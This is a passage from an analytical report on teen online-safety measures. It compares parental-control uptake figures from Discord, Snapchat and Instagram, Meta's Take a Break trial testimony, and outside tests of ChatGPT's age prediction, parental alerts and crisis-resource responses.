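
A family has to know about the tool, have two accounts, send an invitation, have it accepted and stay linked. If 80% of families got through each of these five steps, about a third would be linked, compared with about 3% if half got through each step.

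The teenager's acceptance is the step most likely to make the linked group unrepresentative. A teenager who is hiding an eating disorder has a good reason to decline, so the teenagers at most risk may be the least covered. But parents who already know of a problem may insist on linking. It isn't clear which effect is larger. To find out, a company would have to compare at-risk conversations on linked and unlinked accounts.

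In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI said that linking a parent's and a teenager's accounts would automatically add protections against graphic content, sexual or violent roleplay and extreme beauty ideals. Since August 2026, users whom the system recognises as teenagers have received such protections without a parent's involvement, while the parental controls remain separate and optional, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). Parents still need to link accounts to receive alerts.

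### What the companies told the US Senate

In January 2024 the heads of five social media companies testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee about child sexual exploitation online. Senators followed up with written questions, including how many users under 18 had a parent using the company's supervision tools.

Citron (2024), in *Questions for the Record*, reported that 15,000 parents were connected to 15,500 under-18 users on the chat service Discord on February 2, 2024, and that Discord had about 2.7 million monthly users under 18 in the United States. Spiegel (2024), in *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel*, reported that about 200,000 parents used Snapchat's Family Center and about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts. Snapchat had about 60 million daily users aged 13 to 17 worldwide. Science News Explores' *U.S. lawmakers look for ways to protect kids on social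 media* instead compared the same 400,000 with 20 million teenagers.

| Service | Linked minors | Base | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 15,500 (country not stated) | 2.7 million monthly US users under 18 | 0.57% |
| Snapchat | 400,000 (country not stated) | 60 million daily users aged 13 to 17, worldwide | 0.67% |
| Snapchat | 400,000 (country not stated) | 20 million teenagers | 2.0% |

None of these figures is an exact activation rate. Discord's denominator covers only the United States, but its count of linked children may include some who live abroad, in which case the US share is below 0.57%. Discord's tool was also only about half a year old, which may explain part of the low uptake.

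Snapchat's 60 million is a daily average for 2023. It leaves out teenagers who open the app less often, some of whom may be among the 400,000, so the share of all teenage users was probably lower than 0.67%. The 20 million probably covers only Snapchat's US teenagers. If so, 2% would be right only if every linked teenager lived in the United States. Citron counted users "currently connected", whereas Spiegel counted teenagers who "have linked", which might include some who later unlinked. This difference could explain why Snapchat reported two teenagers for every parent while Discord reported almost exactly one.

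These problems could change the estimates by a factor of about three, but at least about 98% of the teenagers on either service would still have had no linked parent.

Spiegel's answers partly explain this. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, spent $100,000 of its roughly $309 million advertising budget on Family Center in 2022, the year it launched. Snap also promoted its safety features through notifications inside the app, but many parents don't use Snapchat and so wouldn't have seen them.

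Discord also reported that about 278,000 of its US users under 18 changed a default privacy setting in 2023. That is around 10% of the monthly figure and about eighteen times the number of linked children. Citron's answer doesn't separate users who made their accounts more private from those who made them less private.

The other companies disclosed less. X, formerly Twitter, had no parental tools, and TikTok gave no detailed data, according to the NBC News article *Fewer than 1% of parents use social media tools to monitor their children's accounts*. When asked how many people used supervision, Meta (2024), which owns Instagram and Facebook, answered that over 90% of the US parents and teenagers who adopted it still had it 30 days later. Zuckerberg (2024), in *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, had given the committee the same figure at the hearing, also without the number of adopters.

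When asked how many minors had changed their default settings, Meta replied that a large majority kept them. Its first example was the share of teenagers who kept time-management features after adopting them, but those features were off by default at the time, so these teenagers had already changed a default. Its other example did answer the question: 99% of the teenagers it had placed in its strictest content setting were still on that setting a year later. The retention rate of a safeguard that is on by default, unlike that of an opt-in one, is close to its activation rate because it counts everyone the system recognises as a teenager.

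### Where families drop out

According to a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources and quoted by Social Media Today, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had enabled parental supervision by the end of 2022. Of those who had, a single-digit percentage had a parent who had adjusted the settings. If both figures are right, fewer than 1% of Instagram's teenagers had a parent who had adjusted the supervision settings.

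That second loss may matter for ChatGPT. If parents using ChatGPT behave as parents on Instagram did, fewer than one linked family in ten will schedule quiet hours or turn off training. The alerts would be unaffected because they need no further action after linking.

The *Aura Parental Controls Survey* (2023) provides evidence on the earlier steps. In August 2023, the polling company Ipsos questioned 684 US parents for Aura, a firm that sells online safety software. Of these parents, 547 had children who used social media or similar services. In this group, 43% said that video- and image-sharing apps such as Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat had parental controls, 20% believed they had none, and 37% didn't know. Awareness was higher for video streaming services (70%) and lower for discussion apps such as Reddit and Discord (18%).

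A rough calculation can combine this with Meta's figures. Suppose that 43% of parents knew about Instagram's controls and that 90% of links lasted. The final share is then below 10% only if fewer than about 26% of the parents who knew went on to link. On these assumptions, more than half of families don't link because the parents don't know about the controls, and about three-quarters of the rest know but still don't link. The inputs come from different dates and populations, so this is only a sketch, but it suggests that an awareness campaign could at best roughly double the number of linked families, unless it also got more of the parents who already know to act. None of these companies has published how many invitations parents send or how many teenagers accept, so we can't tell how often parents who know about the controls don't send an invitation and how often their teenagers don't accept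 one.

Far more parents report using controls than the companies' figures indicate. In the Ipsos survey, 29% of parents whose children used image-sharing apps said they used the parental controls on them. Part of the gap arises because the question covered several apps at once and the survey included parents of younger children. But 23% of parents whose children used Twitter or similar apps also said they used the controls there, although X still had no such tools in 2024. Some parents were probably thinking of controls on the phone itself, or of a rule they had set at home. Surveys of parents are therefore a poor substitute for a company's own count of linked accounts.

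In *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen's Algorithm and More*, published in May 2026, Meta announced that the number of US teenagers enrolled in Instagram supervision had "more than doubled since last year", but did not give the starting number. The share enrolled could have risen from 1% to just over 2%, leaving about 98% of teenagers not enrolled, or from 10% to just over 20%, leaving just under 80% not enrolled.

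Meta took the increase as a sign that families find the tools useful. It may also reflect teenagers who enrolled a parent to get fewer restrictions, since Instagram users under 16 have needed a parent's consent to loosen their default restrictions since late 2024. Such enrolments would raise the supervision figure while lowering the protection on the account. Meta also replaced separate invitations for Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its virtual-reality service with a single one, so fewer families should drop out at the invitation step, and enrolment may rise further.

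### Instagram's Take a Break reminder

Take a Break is a pop-up that suggests pausing after a set period of continuous use. Instagram launched it in December 2021, and at first teenagers had to turn it on. Much more is known about its uptake than about that of most similar safeguards, because four US states took Meta to trial in August 2026, alleging among other things that the company had misled the public about safety.

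Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, announced Take a Break in a blog post on December 7, 2021, the day before he was due to testify in Congress. He wrote that over 90% of the teenagers who set the reminders in early tests left them on, as SBS reported in *Meta touted its teen safety tool*. An internal document shown at the trial put the share of teenagers using the feature at 1.8%. Mosseri agreed in court that parents had no way of knowing this at the time and that Meta had never disclosed it, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta in child safety trial* (2026).

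Both figures can be true. Out of 1,000 teenagers, 18 turned the reminder on. If 90% of those kept it on, about 16 still had it (1.8% × 90% = 1.6%) and 984 did not. If all 18 had kept it, the total would have been only two higher. If the 1.8% already counted only teenagers who had the reminder on at the time, it shouldn't be multiplied by 90%, and the total is 18 in 1,000.

Quiet Mode, an Instagram feature that silences notifications, shows even more clearly why retention rates are a weak measure of coverage. Its adoption rate in the internal documents was 8.7%. In its Senate answers, Meta reported 30-day retention among US teenagers of over 80% for Take a Break and over 70% for Quiet Mode. Multiplying adoption by retention gives at least 1.4% of teenagers for Take a Break and at least 6.1% for Quiet Mode, so Quiet Mode covered about four times as many despite its lower retention. The dates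 and countries behind these figures may differ, but hardly by enough to reverse the order. One likely reason for the gap is that Instagram prompted teenagers to turn on Quiet Mode when they were using the app late at night, so they didn't have to find it themselves.

The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* collects reports of testimony by George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's wellbeing team in 2022 and early 2023, who gave lower numbers for Take Break. His team found that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users switched the reminder on and then took the break, and a later review put the figure at 0.2%. These numbers don't conflict with the 1.8% either, since they include only teenagers who acted on the reminder, not everyone who had it. Dividing 0.165% by 1.8% suggests that perhaps one in eleven teenagers with the reminder ever paused because of it,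 though the two counts may cover different periods. If that is roughly right, Take Break had low uptake and also rarely led to a break among the teenagers who had it.

Staff had considered turning the reminder on for everyone. Volichenko testified that Instagram rejected the idea because it expected the change to lower its core metrics, which track how much people use the app. He described a fear of large declines that several levels of management would have had to explain to their superiors. SBS reported that leadership also declined to turn on Quiet Mode by default for younger teenagers, even though the setting was hard to find. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, conceded that the company knew fewer people would use the tools if they were off by default.

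A break reminder that works reduces use almost by definition, and Meta earns more when people use its apps for longer. Meta, which chose the default, therefore had a direct financial interest in low coverage. Volichenko's account comes from one former employee, but Fogu, who still worked at Meta, agreed with the part about adoption.

Meta turned Take a Break on by default for teenagers in September 2024, nearly three years after launching it and about a year after the states sued.

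Mosseri denied that Instagram had stalled and said of the original launch that "most teens didn't want it" and that the company had gone ahead anyway, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). He conceded that the reminder had helped less than he had hoped, but called the early uptake "entirely moot" now that the reminder was on by default. He also described it as one of many features whose effects had to add up, and objected to the states' emphasis on its low usage, as ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026).

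Offering many features can extend coverage, since ten tools that each reached a different 2% of teenagers would together reach 20%. But the teenagers who turn on one wellbeing setting are probably the ones who turn on others, in which case ten tools would reach hardly more teenagers than one tool would. The early uptake doesn't matter for a teenager who opens Instagram today, but it mattered for those who used the app between 2021 and 2024 and is still relevant to predicting how an opt-in safeguard will do on another product.

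Under cross-examination, Volichenko conceded to Meta that even the low share amounted to hundreds of thousands of teenagers. At a rate of 0.2%, that would imply a base of 100 million or more, so the count and the percentage are both accurate, and which one a speaker prefers depends on what they want to show. He accepted that a teenager who opens the app many times a day for short periods would never trigger the reminder, so 100% uptake was never the right target. He also said that an internal communication about the tool had been accurate, and that he objected to a goal he thought too modest.

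The switch to a default almost certainly raised *a* substantially. In 2025 Meta said that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 kept the default restrictions on their accounts, over fifty times the old uptake of Take a Break. The comparison somewhat overstates the default's effect, because the 97% covers the restrictions as a group and users this age can't remove them without a parent's consent. It also doesn't show whether more teenagers put the phone down. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that people could simply snooze the reminder.

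### Does low uptake reflect an informed choice?

Companies can reply that most families know about these tools and have decided against them. If so, low coverage would reflect what parents want, and companies would have little to fix.

The Ipsos survey partly supports this argument. Among the 381 parents who didn't use controls on at least some services, 60% said it was because they trusted their children to make good decisions. Only 13% called the controls ineffective, and only 9% found them hard to set up. Many families also supervise in other ways, so a family with no linked account may still have an attentive parent. For example, 47% of the parents who had social media accounts followed their children on social media.

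However, 29% of the non-users said they hadn't known the controls existed, and they can't have made an informed choice. Parents could give more than one reason, so the share of non-users who cited trust without also saying they were unaware is between 31% and 60%. The informed-choice argument could hold for that share, if we take their answers at face value.

There is some reason to doubt that trust explains why parents don't use the controls. Of the parents whose children used image-sharing apps, 78% were very or somewhat concerned about it and 29% said they used the controls, so at least 49% were concerned but didn't report using them. Some may have sensibly decided that the controls wouldn't help, but too few gave that reason for it to account for half of parents. Trust may also be an easy answer for parents who had never thought about the question before a pollster asked it.

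Trusting a child is a better reason to decline some controls than others. A parent who trusts a sixteen-year-old to manage her time has a good reason to leave quiet hours off. The same parent might still want to know if the teenager told a chatbot she was thinking of suicide, since suicidal thoughts aren't a matter of good or bad decisions. The survey's questions covered parental controls in general and social media, so the results can't show how many parents would decline such an alert.

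Mosseri made the same argument about teenagers when he said that most of them didn't want Take a Break. The argument is that people who leave a setting off don't want it. By that reasoning, the 99% of teenagers who stayed on Instagram's strictest content setting must have wanted strict filtering, which is hard to believe. A simpler explanation is that most users leave most settings unchanged, as research on defaults would predict. Uptake alone is therefore weak evidence of whether users want a setting. How they respond to the reminder once it appears is better evidence, and if only about one in eleven took the break, Mosseri may have been partly right about what teenagers wanted.

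A substantial minority of people who don't use parental controls have probably made an informed choice not to, and the share may be higher for time limits. But informed choice can't plausibly explain adoption rates of 1 or 2%.

### Linked accounts on ChatGPT

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many ChatGPT accounts are linked, or what share of its teenage users have linked accounts. ChatGPT must have many teenage users, since a 2026 survey by Common Sense Media found that 67% of Americans aged 9 to 17 had used AI chatbots, and 40% named ChatGPT.

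The social media figures suggest a linking rate between 0.5% and 10%, but ChatGPT could fall outside that range. Many parents already have a ChatGPT account, whereas few had a reason to join Discord, so one of the five steps should be easier. News coverage of teenagers' conversations with chatbots about suicide may also have made parents more alert. But a parent who thinks of ChatGPT as a homework tool may see no need for supervision. Using the other shares from the earlier worked example (0.9, 0.8 and 0.5), the effective reach of an alert would be 0.7% with a 2% linking rate and 3.6% with a 10% linking rate.

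Meta could raise uptake of Take a Break on its own by changing a setting. OpenAI can't do the same for parental alerts, because it has to know who the parent is. An OpenAI representative defended the identity checks by asking Tech Times UK to imagine the company connecting a teenager "to the wrong parent — or even worse, a bad actor". That risk is serious, because an abusive adult could learn from an alert that a child had been confiding in someone. Some of the drop-out therefore results from a check that is worth having.

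The losses at the other steps look easier to reduce. OpenAI could ask every teenager at sign-up to invite a parent or decline. Parents would then not have to discover the tool themselves, and OpenAI could count how many teenagers declined. It could also follow Instagram and require a parent's agreement before a teenager relaxes certain settings. That would probably link more accounts, but only those of teenagers who wanted fewer restrictions and had a parent willing to agree.

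## Recognising the right user and the right moment

Nobody has to find a safeguard in a menu if it is on by default, but the company needs software to determine when it applies. ChatGPT's teen mode relies on two detectors. One estimates whether the person using an account is under 18, and how often it succeeds largely determines the factor *d*. The other checks what the user writes for signs of a crisis, and its sensitivity is a large part of *t*. Alerts to parents also require a linked account, which most families probably don't have.

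### Why a good detector still makes many mistakes

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, and 10% of them belong to minors. Its age detector correctly flags 88% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults. These numbers are invented, although the 88% matches a figure journalists have reported for ChatGPT. The detector flags 88,000 minors and misses 12,000. It also flags 45,000 of the 900,000 adults, so about a third of the 133,000 accounts in teen mode belong to adults.

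A 5% false-positive rate produces this many false flags because there are nine adults for every minor. The problem gets worse as the detector's target gets rarer. The table applies the same sensitivity and false-positive rate to three cases. The last uses OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

| Target, per million users | Real cases | Caught | Missed | False positives | Share of flags that are wrong |
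|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors, at 10% of users | 100,000 | 88,000 | 12,000 | 45,000 | 34% |
| Minors, at 2% of users | 20,000 | 17,600 | 2,400 | 49,000 | 74% |
| Users in a suicidal crisis, at 0.15% | 1,500 | 1,320 | 180 | 49,925 | 97% |

A detector with a tolerable error rate for identifying a user's age would be useless for sending automatic crisis alerts. For even half of the crisis flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.13%. OpenAI describes the same trade-off in a footnote to its October 2025 figures, saying that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, much as an accurate test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

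Detectors like these usually produce a score, and the company chooses the score at which the software acts. Lowering that threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false positives. A sensitivity figure therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the software looks at how long an account has existed, the times of day its owner is active, how they use it over time, and the age they stated. The current help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user discusses. If the software concludes that an account registered to an adult may belong to a minor, it moves the account into teen mode, and OpenAI emails the user an invitation to verify their age. An adult can do this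 with a live selfie or an identity document through Persona, an outside verification company. Anyone who ignores the email can keep using ChatGPT in teen mode.

OpenAI also says that when it isn't confident about a user's age, or has incomplete information, it defaults to the safer experience. If OpenAI applied that rule strictly, most new accounts would start in teen mode, because they have no history. They evidently don't, so OpenAI must accept some doubt, but it hasn't said how much.

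Neither page gives an error rate, though the help page says age prediction "is not perfect". Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder reports about 100 million weekly users under 18. Together, these figures would mean that ChatGPT treated around 12 million minors as adults. The figures date from early 2026, and OpenAI may have improved the system since.

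The 12% miss rate is also hard to interpret without knowing which minors it covers. A teenager who gives a true birth date goes into teen mode automatically, so the system should miss very few of them. If 70% of minors gave their true age and the system recognised all of them, an overall miss rate of 12% would mean that it missed 40% of those who lied. If the 12% covers only minors who lied, the overall miss rate under the same assumptions would be below 4%. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing separate miss rates for the two groups.

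Age prediction doesn't cover all teenage use. It relies on signals from an account, so a teenager who uses ChatGPT without logging in has no history for the software to assess and no linked parent to alert. A teenager who borrows a parent's account may be even harder to identify. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once an adult has verified it, so the teenager's later behaviour wouldn't move that account into teen mode. OpenAI hasn't published how much teenage use happens in either of these ways.

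### Test accounts with a false birth date

The most detailed outside evidence on this is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on October 7. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a US group that advises families on technology. The institute's testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, roughly half before teen mode launched on August 18 (July 13 to August 17) and half after (August 25 to September 28). They rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

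Common Sense Media says that philanthropy and industry both fund the institute, and that the industry funders include makers of products it evaluates. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that OpenAI is one of Common Sense Media's funders. If OpenAI's money influenced the assessment, it probably made the findings more favourable to OpenAI. But an organisation that campaigns for children's safety also has reasons to look for failures.

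To test age prediction, the institute registered several accounts to 19-year-olds, and its testers then behaved like much younger users. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT mentioned that age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved into teen mode.

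OpenAI responded that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting a stated age, and that an age prediction can take up to two weeks (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). In the meantime, users get added content protections, though weaker ones than in teen mode.

This is a fair objection to part of the finding, because a seven-day test can't show what would have happened on the fourteenth day. The institute therefore doesn't know whether these accounts would have stayed in the adult version. It is also reasonable not to switch an account because of one message, since adults write "I'm 13" in stories and jokes.

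But if OpenAI is right about the two weeks, a teenager who gives a false birth date can go that long without full protection, and can restart the wait by opening a new account. A week of middle-school homework, together with repeated statements that the user is 13, also seems like enough reason to at least request verification. OpenAI hasn't said what the interim protections are, and the testers saw no visible change in how ChatGPT handled sensitive content.

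The institute worries that parents will read a reply suited to a 13-year-old and assume teen mode is on. Parents can check the account settings, which show whether ChatGPT treats the user as under 18 or as an adult.

### From a message to an alert

OpenAI uses software to flag conversations for possible parental alerts. Trained reviewers read each flagged conversation, and if they see a serious concern, OpenAI contacts the linked parent by email, text message or phone notification. Lauren Jonas, the company's head of youth and families, told Engadget in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that full-time employees review everything the software flags and aim to notify parents within an hour of the prompt.

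For these alerts, *t* is therefore the product of three shares: the share of conversations warranting an alert that the software flags, the share of those that the reviewer agrees are serious, and the share of the resulting messages that arrive in time to be useful. If each share were 80%, about half of the warranted alerts would reach a parent in time.

OpenAI states on its current help page that alerts aren't real-time monitoring and may not identify every concern. Alerts about disordered eating cover only ordinary chats, not ChatGPT Work or the coding tool Codex. OpenAI announced these alerts on August 18, but the institute found that they did not go live until September 10.

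In earlier tests, in November 2025, Common Sense Media sent messages that explicitly mentioned suicide and self-harm. Alerts took from 24 to more than 48 hours to arrive, according to Engadget, and sometimes never came.

In 2026 the institute tested how much it takes to set off an alert. It created more than a dozen free accounts with no history, registered them to teenagers and linked each to a parent's account. The testers played four invented teenagers aged 13 to 17, one with suicidal thoughts, one who self-harmed and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the testers were explicit from the first few exchanges. None of the parents' accounts received an alert.

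The wider tests went differently. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from one linked account registered to a 13-year-old. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of these warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline. Two alerts arrived. The first came three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the second three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another such account, and 251 of them warranted a crisis resource. Two alerts came again, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, but each came within an hour of testing on that topic. Neither gave the time of the conversation, which makes them harder for a parent to act on, and OpenAI didn't repeat them as testers kept writing about the same subjects.

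Counting alerts by account is more informative than counting them by prompt. Both long-running accounts produced alerts, and none of the new ones did. Dividing the four alerts by the 792 warranted prompts gives 0.5%, but that isn't how often the system works. A prompt can deserve a hotline number without deserving a message to a parent, and a parent who has already heard that their child may be suicidal doesn't need another 200 messages about it.

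The institute infers that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history and not on how serious a message is. Of the 15 accounts, only the two long-running ones received alerts. This is unlikely to be chance, since the probability of picking those two accounts at random is 1 in 105.

However, the long-running accounts differed from the new ones in more than age. They were paid accounts, had probably been linked to a parent for longer, and contained far more crisis messages, which gave the software more chances to flag one. The first alert after the launch also came from a test on August 28, three days after that round began, so unless the account was already in use, it had days of history rather than weeks.

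A user's earlier conversations could still affect whether an alert is sent. In May 2026, OpenAI described what it calls safety summaries, short notes on earlier conversations that help ChatGPT recognise risk building across several chats. The company hasn't said whether alerts draw on them. If they do, the institute's main worry seems reasonable, because a teenager who has spent months asking about homework would have no worrying notes on file on the day of a first disclosure.

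### What zero alerts can prove

OpenAI's main objection is that accounts take time to link. It told ABC News that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were active. This wait applies only when accounts are first linked. OpenAI told Tech Times UK that it has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour after that initial wait.

The Youth AI Safety Institute rechecked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusions but didn't publish how many accounts were in each group. Fowler (2026), writing from within the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, says only that alerts were missing "well beyond that window".

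The number matters because it determines how much the absence of alerts can prove. Suppose that each of *n* independent accounts has the same probability *p* of producing an alert. The chance of seeing none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, which is the highest alert rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

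"More than a dozen" means at least 13. The table shows the bound for 13 accounts and for fewer, in case some have to be dropped because their links were too recent. The last column gives the chance of seeing no alerts if the system caught half of such cases.

| Accounts that count | Upper bound on the alert rate | Chance of no alerts if the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 31% | 0.4% |
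| 5 | 45% | 3% |
| 3 | 63% | 12.5% |

With all 13 accounts, the test rules out any system a parent would call reliable. With five, it is still strong evidence against a system that catches most cases. With three, the system could be working half the time and the testers could have been unlucky.

The accounts weren't fully independent either, because the testers used only four characters. If the software treats all conversations by the same character alike, the test amounts to four observations, and the upper bound is 53% even before dropping any accounts. The effective number of observations is probably between four and the number of accounts, since the conversations differed in length and wording.

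The bound also applies only to conversations like these, which lasted an hour or less and took place on new accounts. A more convincing test would link the accounts, wait two days, and fill half of them with ordinary schoolwork before any disclosure. That would separate the effects of account history and a recent link. If a group of 30 accounts produced no alerts, the upper bound would be about 10%.

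If OpenAI's explanation is right, it changes the diagnosis more than the outcome. The fault would lie in *a*, not *t*, because the alerts weren't yet active even though the testers had linked the accounts. Parents had no way of knowing this. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, said that linking the accounts enabled alerts by default and didn't mention a wait. After the tests, OpenAI added a warning to the page that it may take "up to a few hours" before it can send alerts.

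### Crisis resources before and after the launch

Besides sending an alert, ChatGPT can respond to a teenager in crisis by giving a hotline number or urging them to see a doctor. Neither requires a linked parent. The institute ran the same 390 mental-health prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch. Its psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT responded to those 201.

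| Response | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, comes from the 74% figure. By the same measure, it missed 23% before the launch. The difference is about six prompts out of 201 and could easily be due to chance. The fall in mentions of hotlines and the rise in mentions of a trusted adult are larger and less likely to be due to chance.

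Results varied widely between topics. The share of responses naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression, from 64% to 32% for psychosis, and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT did not name a hotline for eating disorders in either round. The share of responses offering any resource stayed at 88% for suicide and self-harm and rose from 78% to 83% for eating disorders. The institute wanted at least 95% on each of five severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three of them: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating.

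ChatGPT also asked questions far less often after the launch. Before it, almost every response to these prompts contained at least one, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13% did. The share of responses urging immediate action fell from 88% to 78%. Yet the institute's clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before.

None of this shows that teen mode caused the changes. The two rounds took place weeks apart, and OpenAI may have updated the underlying model in between, as the institute acknowledges. Testing adult accounts on the same prompts at the same times would have helped. If hotlines had also become rarer in the responses to those accounts, a model update would be the more likely cause.

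The institute also didn't calculate how often its raters agreed. This probably matters little for judging whether a response contains a hotline number, which is easy to see, but it matters more for judging which prompts warranted one. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge ChatGPT's responses in similar conversations, they agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. Clinicians may not be able to distinguish warranted from unwarranted cases clearly enough to justify requiring a score of 95%.

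OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 over the same period, but gave no figures. Both accounts could be true, because real teenagers don't raise these topics in the same proportions as the testers, and a total could rise because more teenagers were using ChatGPT. A rate per at-risk conversation, broken down by topic, would be much more useful than a total.

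### Reminders and limits in the same tests

Break reminders are on for everyone in teen mode, so they don't share the low uptake of Instagram's Take a Break, but they almost never appeared. Testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, each in a single conversation of more than 150 messages, or about an hour and a half of chatting. No reminder appeared during three-hour sessions in which testers sent close to 400 prompts spread over different chats.

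The reminder seems to track the length of a single chat, not the total time a teenager spends on the app. Someone who opens a new chat for each question could use ChatGPT all evening without seeing a reminder. Most of the 2,000 prompts didn't call for a break, so the rate of two reminders across all of them doesn't measure sensitivity, but the three-hour sessions surely did call for one. For this safeguard, *a* is close to 1 and *t* may be close to 0.

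The homework reminder had the opposite problem. It is supposed to detect when a teenager wants ChatGPT to do an assignment and suggest a tutoring mode instead. It appeared in 91% of the runs in which that mode was off. ChatGPT then completed the assignment 80 times out of 80, compared with about 80% of the time before the launch. In these tests, *t* was high and *e* was about zero. OpenAI told Fried that it had deliberately made the parent-set study hours easy to leave, after consulting education experts and teenagers. That choice is defensible for homework, provided that parents understand it.

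Several protections did work. ChatGPT refused every request for explicit romantic or sexual roleplay, before and after the launch. It generally didn't provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and it refused to help a teenager hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother. The hotlines it named were current. Its advice on friendships, puberty and coming out was mostly suitable for the age group. Quiet hours worked unless the teenager changed the time zone on their device.

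Limits on violent roleplay were weaker. In one test, ChatGPT declined to act out a scene in which a woman threatened herself with a gun, but began narrating it in the next sentence. The ban on romance also had gaps. When testers asked questions such as "Are you cheating on me?", ChatGPT answered as a partner. It seems to recognise explicit requests better than implied ones. If so, it may also miss signs of a crisis, because teenagers often describe distress indirectly.

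### OpenAI's own figures on sensitive conversations

OpenAI has far better data on real conversations than any outside tester. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. By September 2026, the company claimed more than a billion weekly users. If the rate for suicidal planning or intent hasn't changed, it now represents about 1.5 million people a week.

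These estimates also depend on a detector, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change them substantially. If the true rate were 0.10%, a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of only 0.07% would report 0.15%. A detector that raised no false alarms but found only half of the cases would also report 0.15% if the true rate were 0.30%. Readers can't tell from the published figure alone which case applies, although the true rates differ by a factor of three.

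The figures also cover users of all ages. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a rate for teenagers, so nobody outside the company knows how many cases should trigger a parental alert. Applying the general rate to the reported 100 million users under 18 would give about 150,000 cases a week, but the rate for teenagers could easily differ from the rate for adults.

OpenAI has published more about how ChatGPT responds. An updated version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 hard test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The 91% isn't comparable to the 88% in the institute's test. OpenAI picks its test cases because they are likely to make the model fail, and it grades the whole response, whereas the institute checked whether the response contained a resource.

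The newest figures are from May 2026, when OpenAI reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. It didn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The update included no new estimate of how common these conversations are.

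These results all concern ChatGPT's replies to users. OpenAI has not published the sensitivity or false-positive rate of the software that flags conversations for its reviewers. In 2025 it acknowledged that some content had got past its blocking filters, usually because the classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

### The cost of acting too often

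OpenAI could catch more teenagers and more crises by lowering both thresholds. Lowering the age-prediction threshold would mainly burden adults misclassified as teenagers, who lose access to some content until they prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were stuck in teen mode and felt that verification invaded their privacy. Persona deletes the selfies and documents within seven days and OpenAI never receives them, which should reassure some people but not everyone. If 5% of 900 million adults were misclassified, 45 million people would have to verify their age or use a restricted product.

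Even so, misclassifying an adult as a teenager is a fairly minor inconvenience for that adult and can be fixed in minutes, while a missed teenager may go without protection for months. That is a reason to set a low threshold for treating users as teenagers, at least in countries where verification is easy.

For alerts, a simple rule shows what the threshold should depend on. Let *B* be the benefit of alerting a parent when a teenager is in danger, and *C* the harm of alerting one for no reason. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, an alert does more good than harm on average when

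*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

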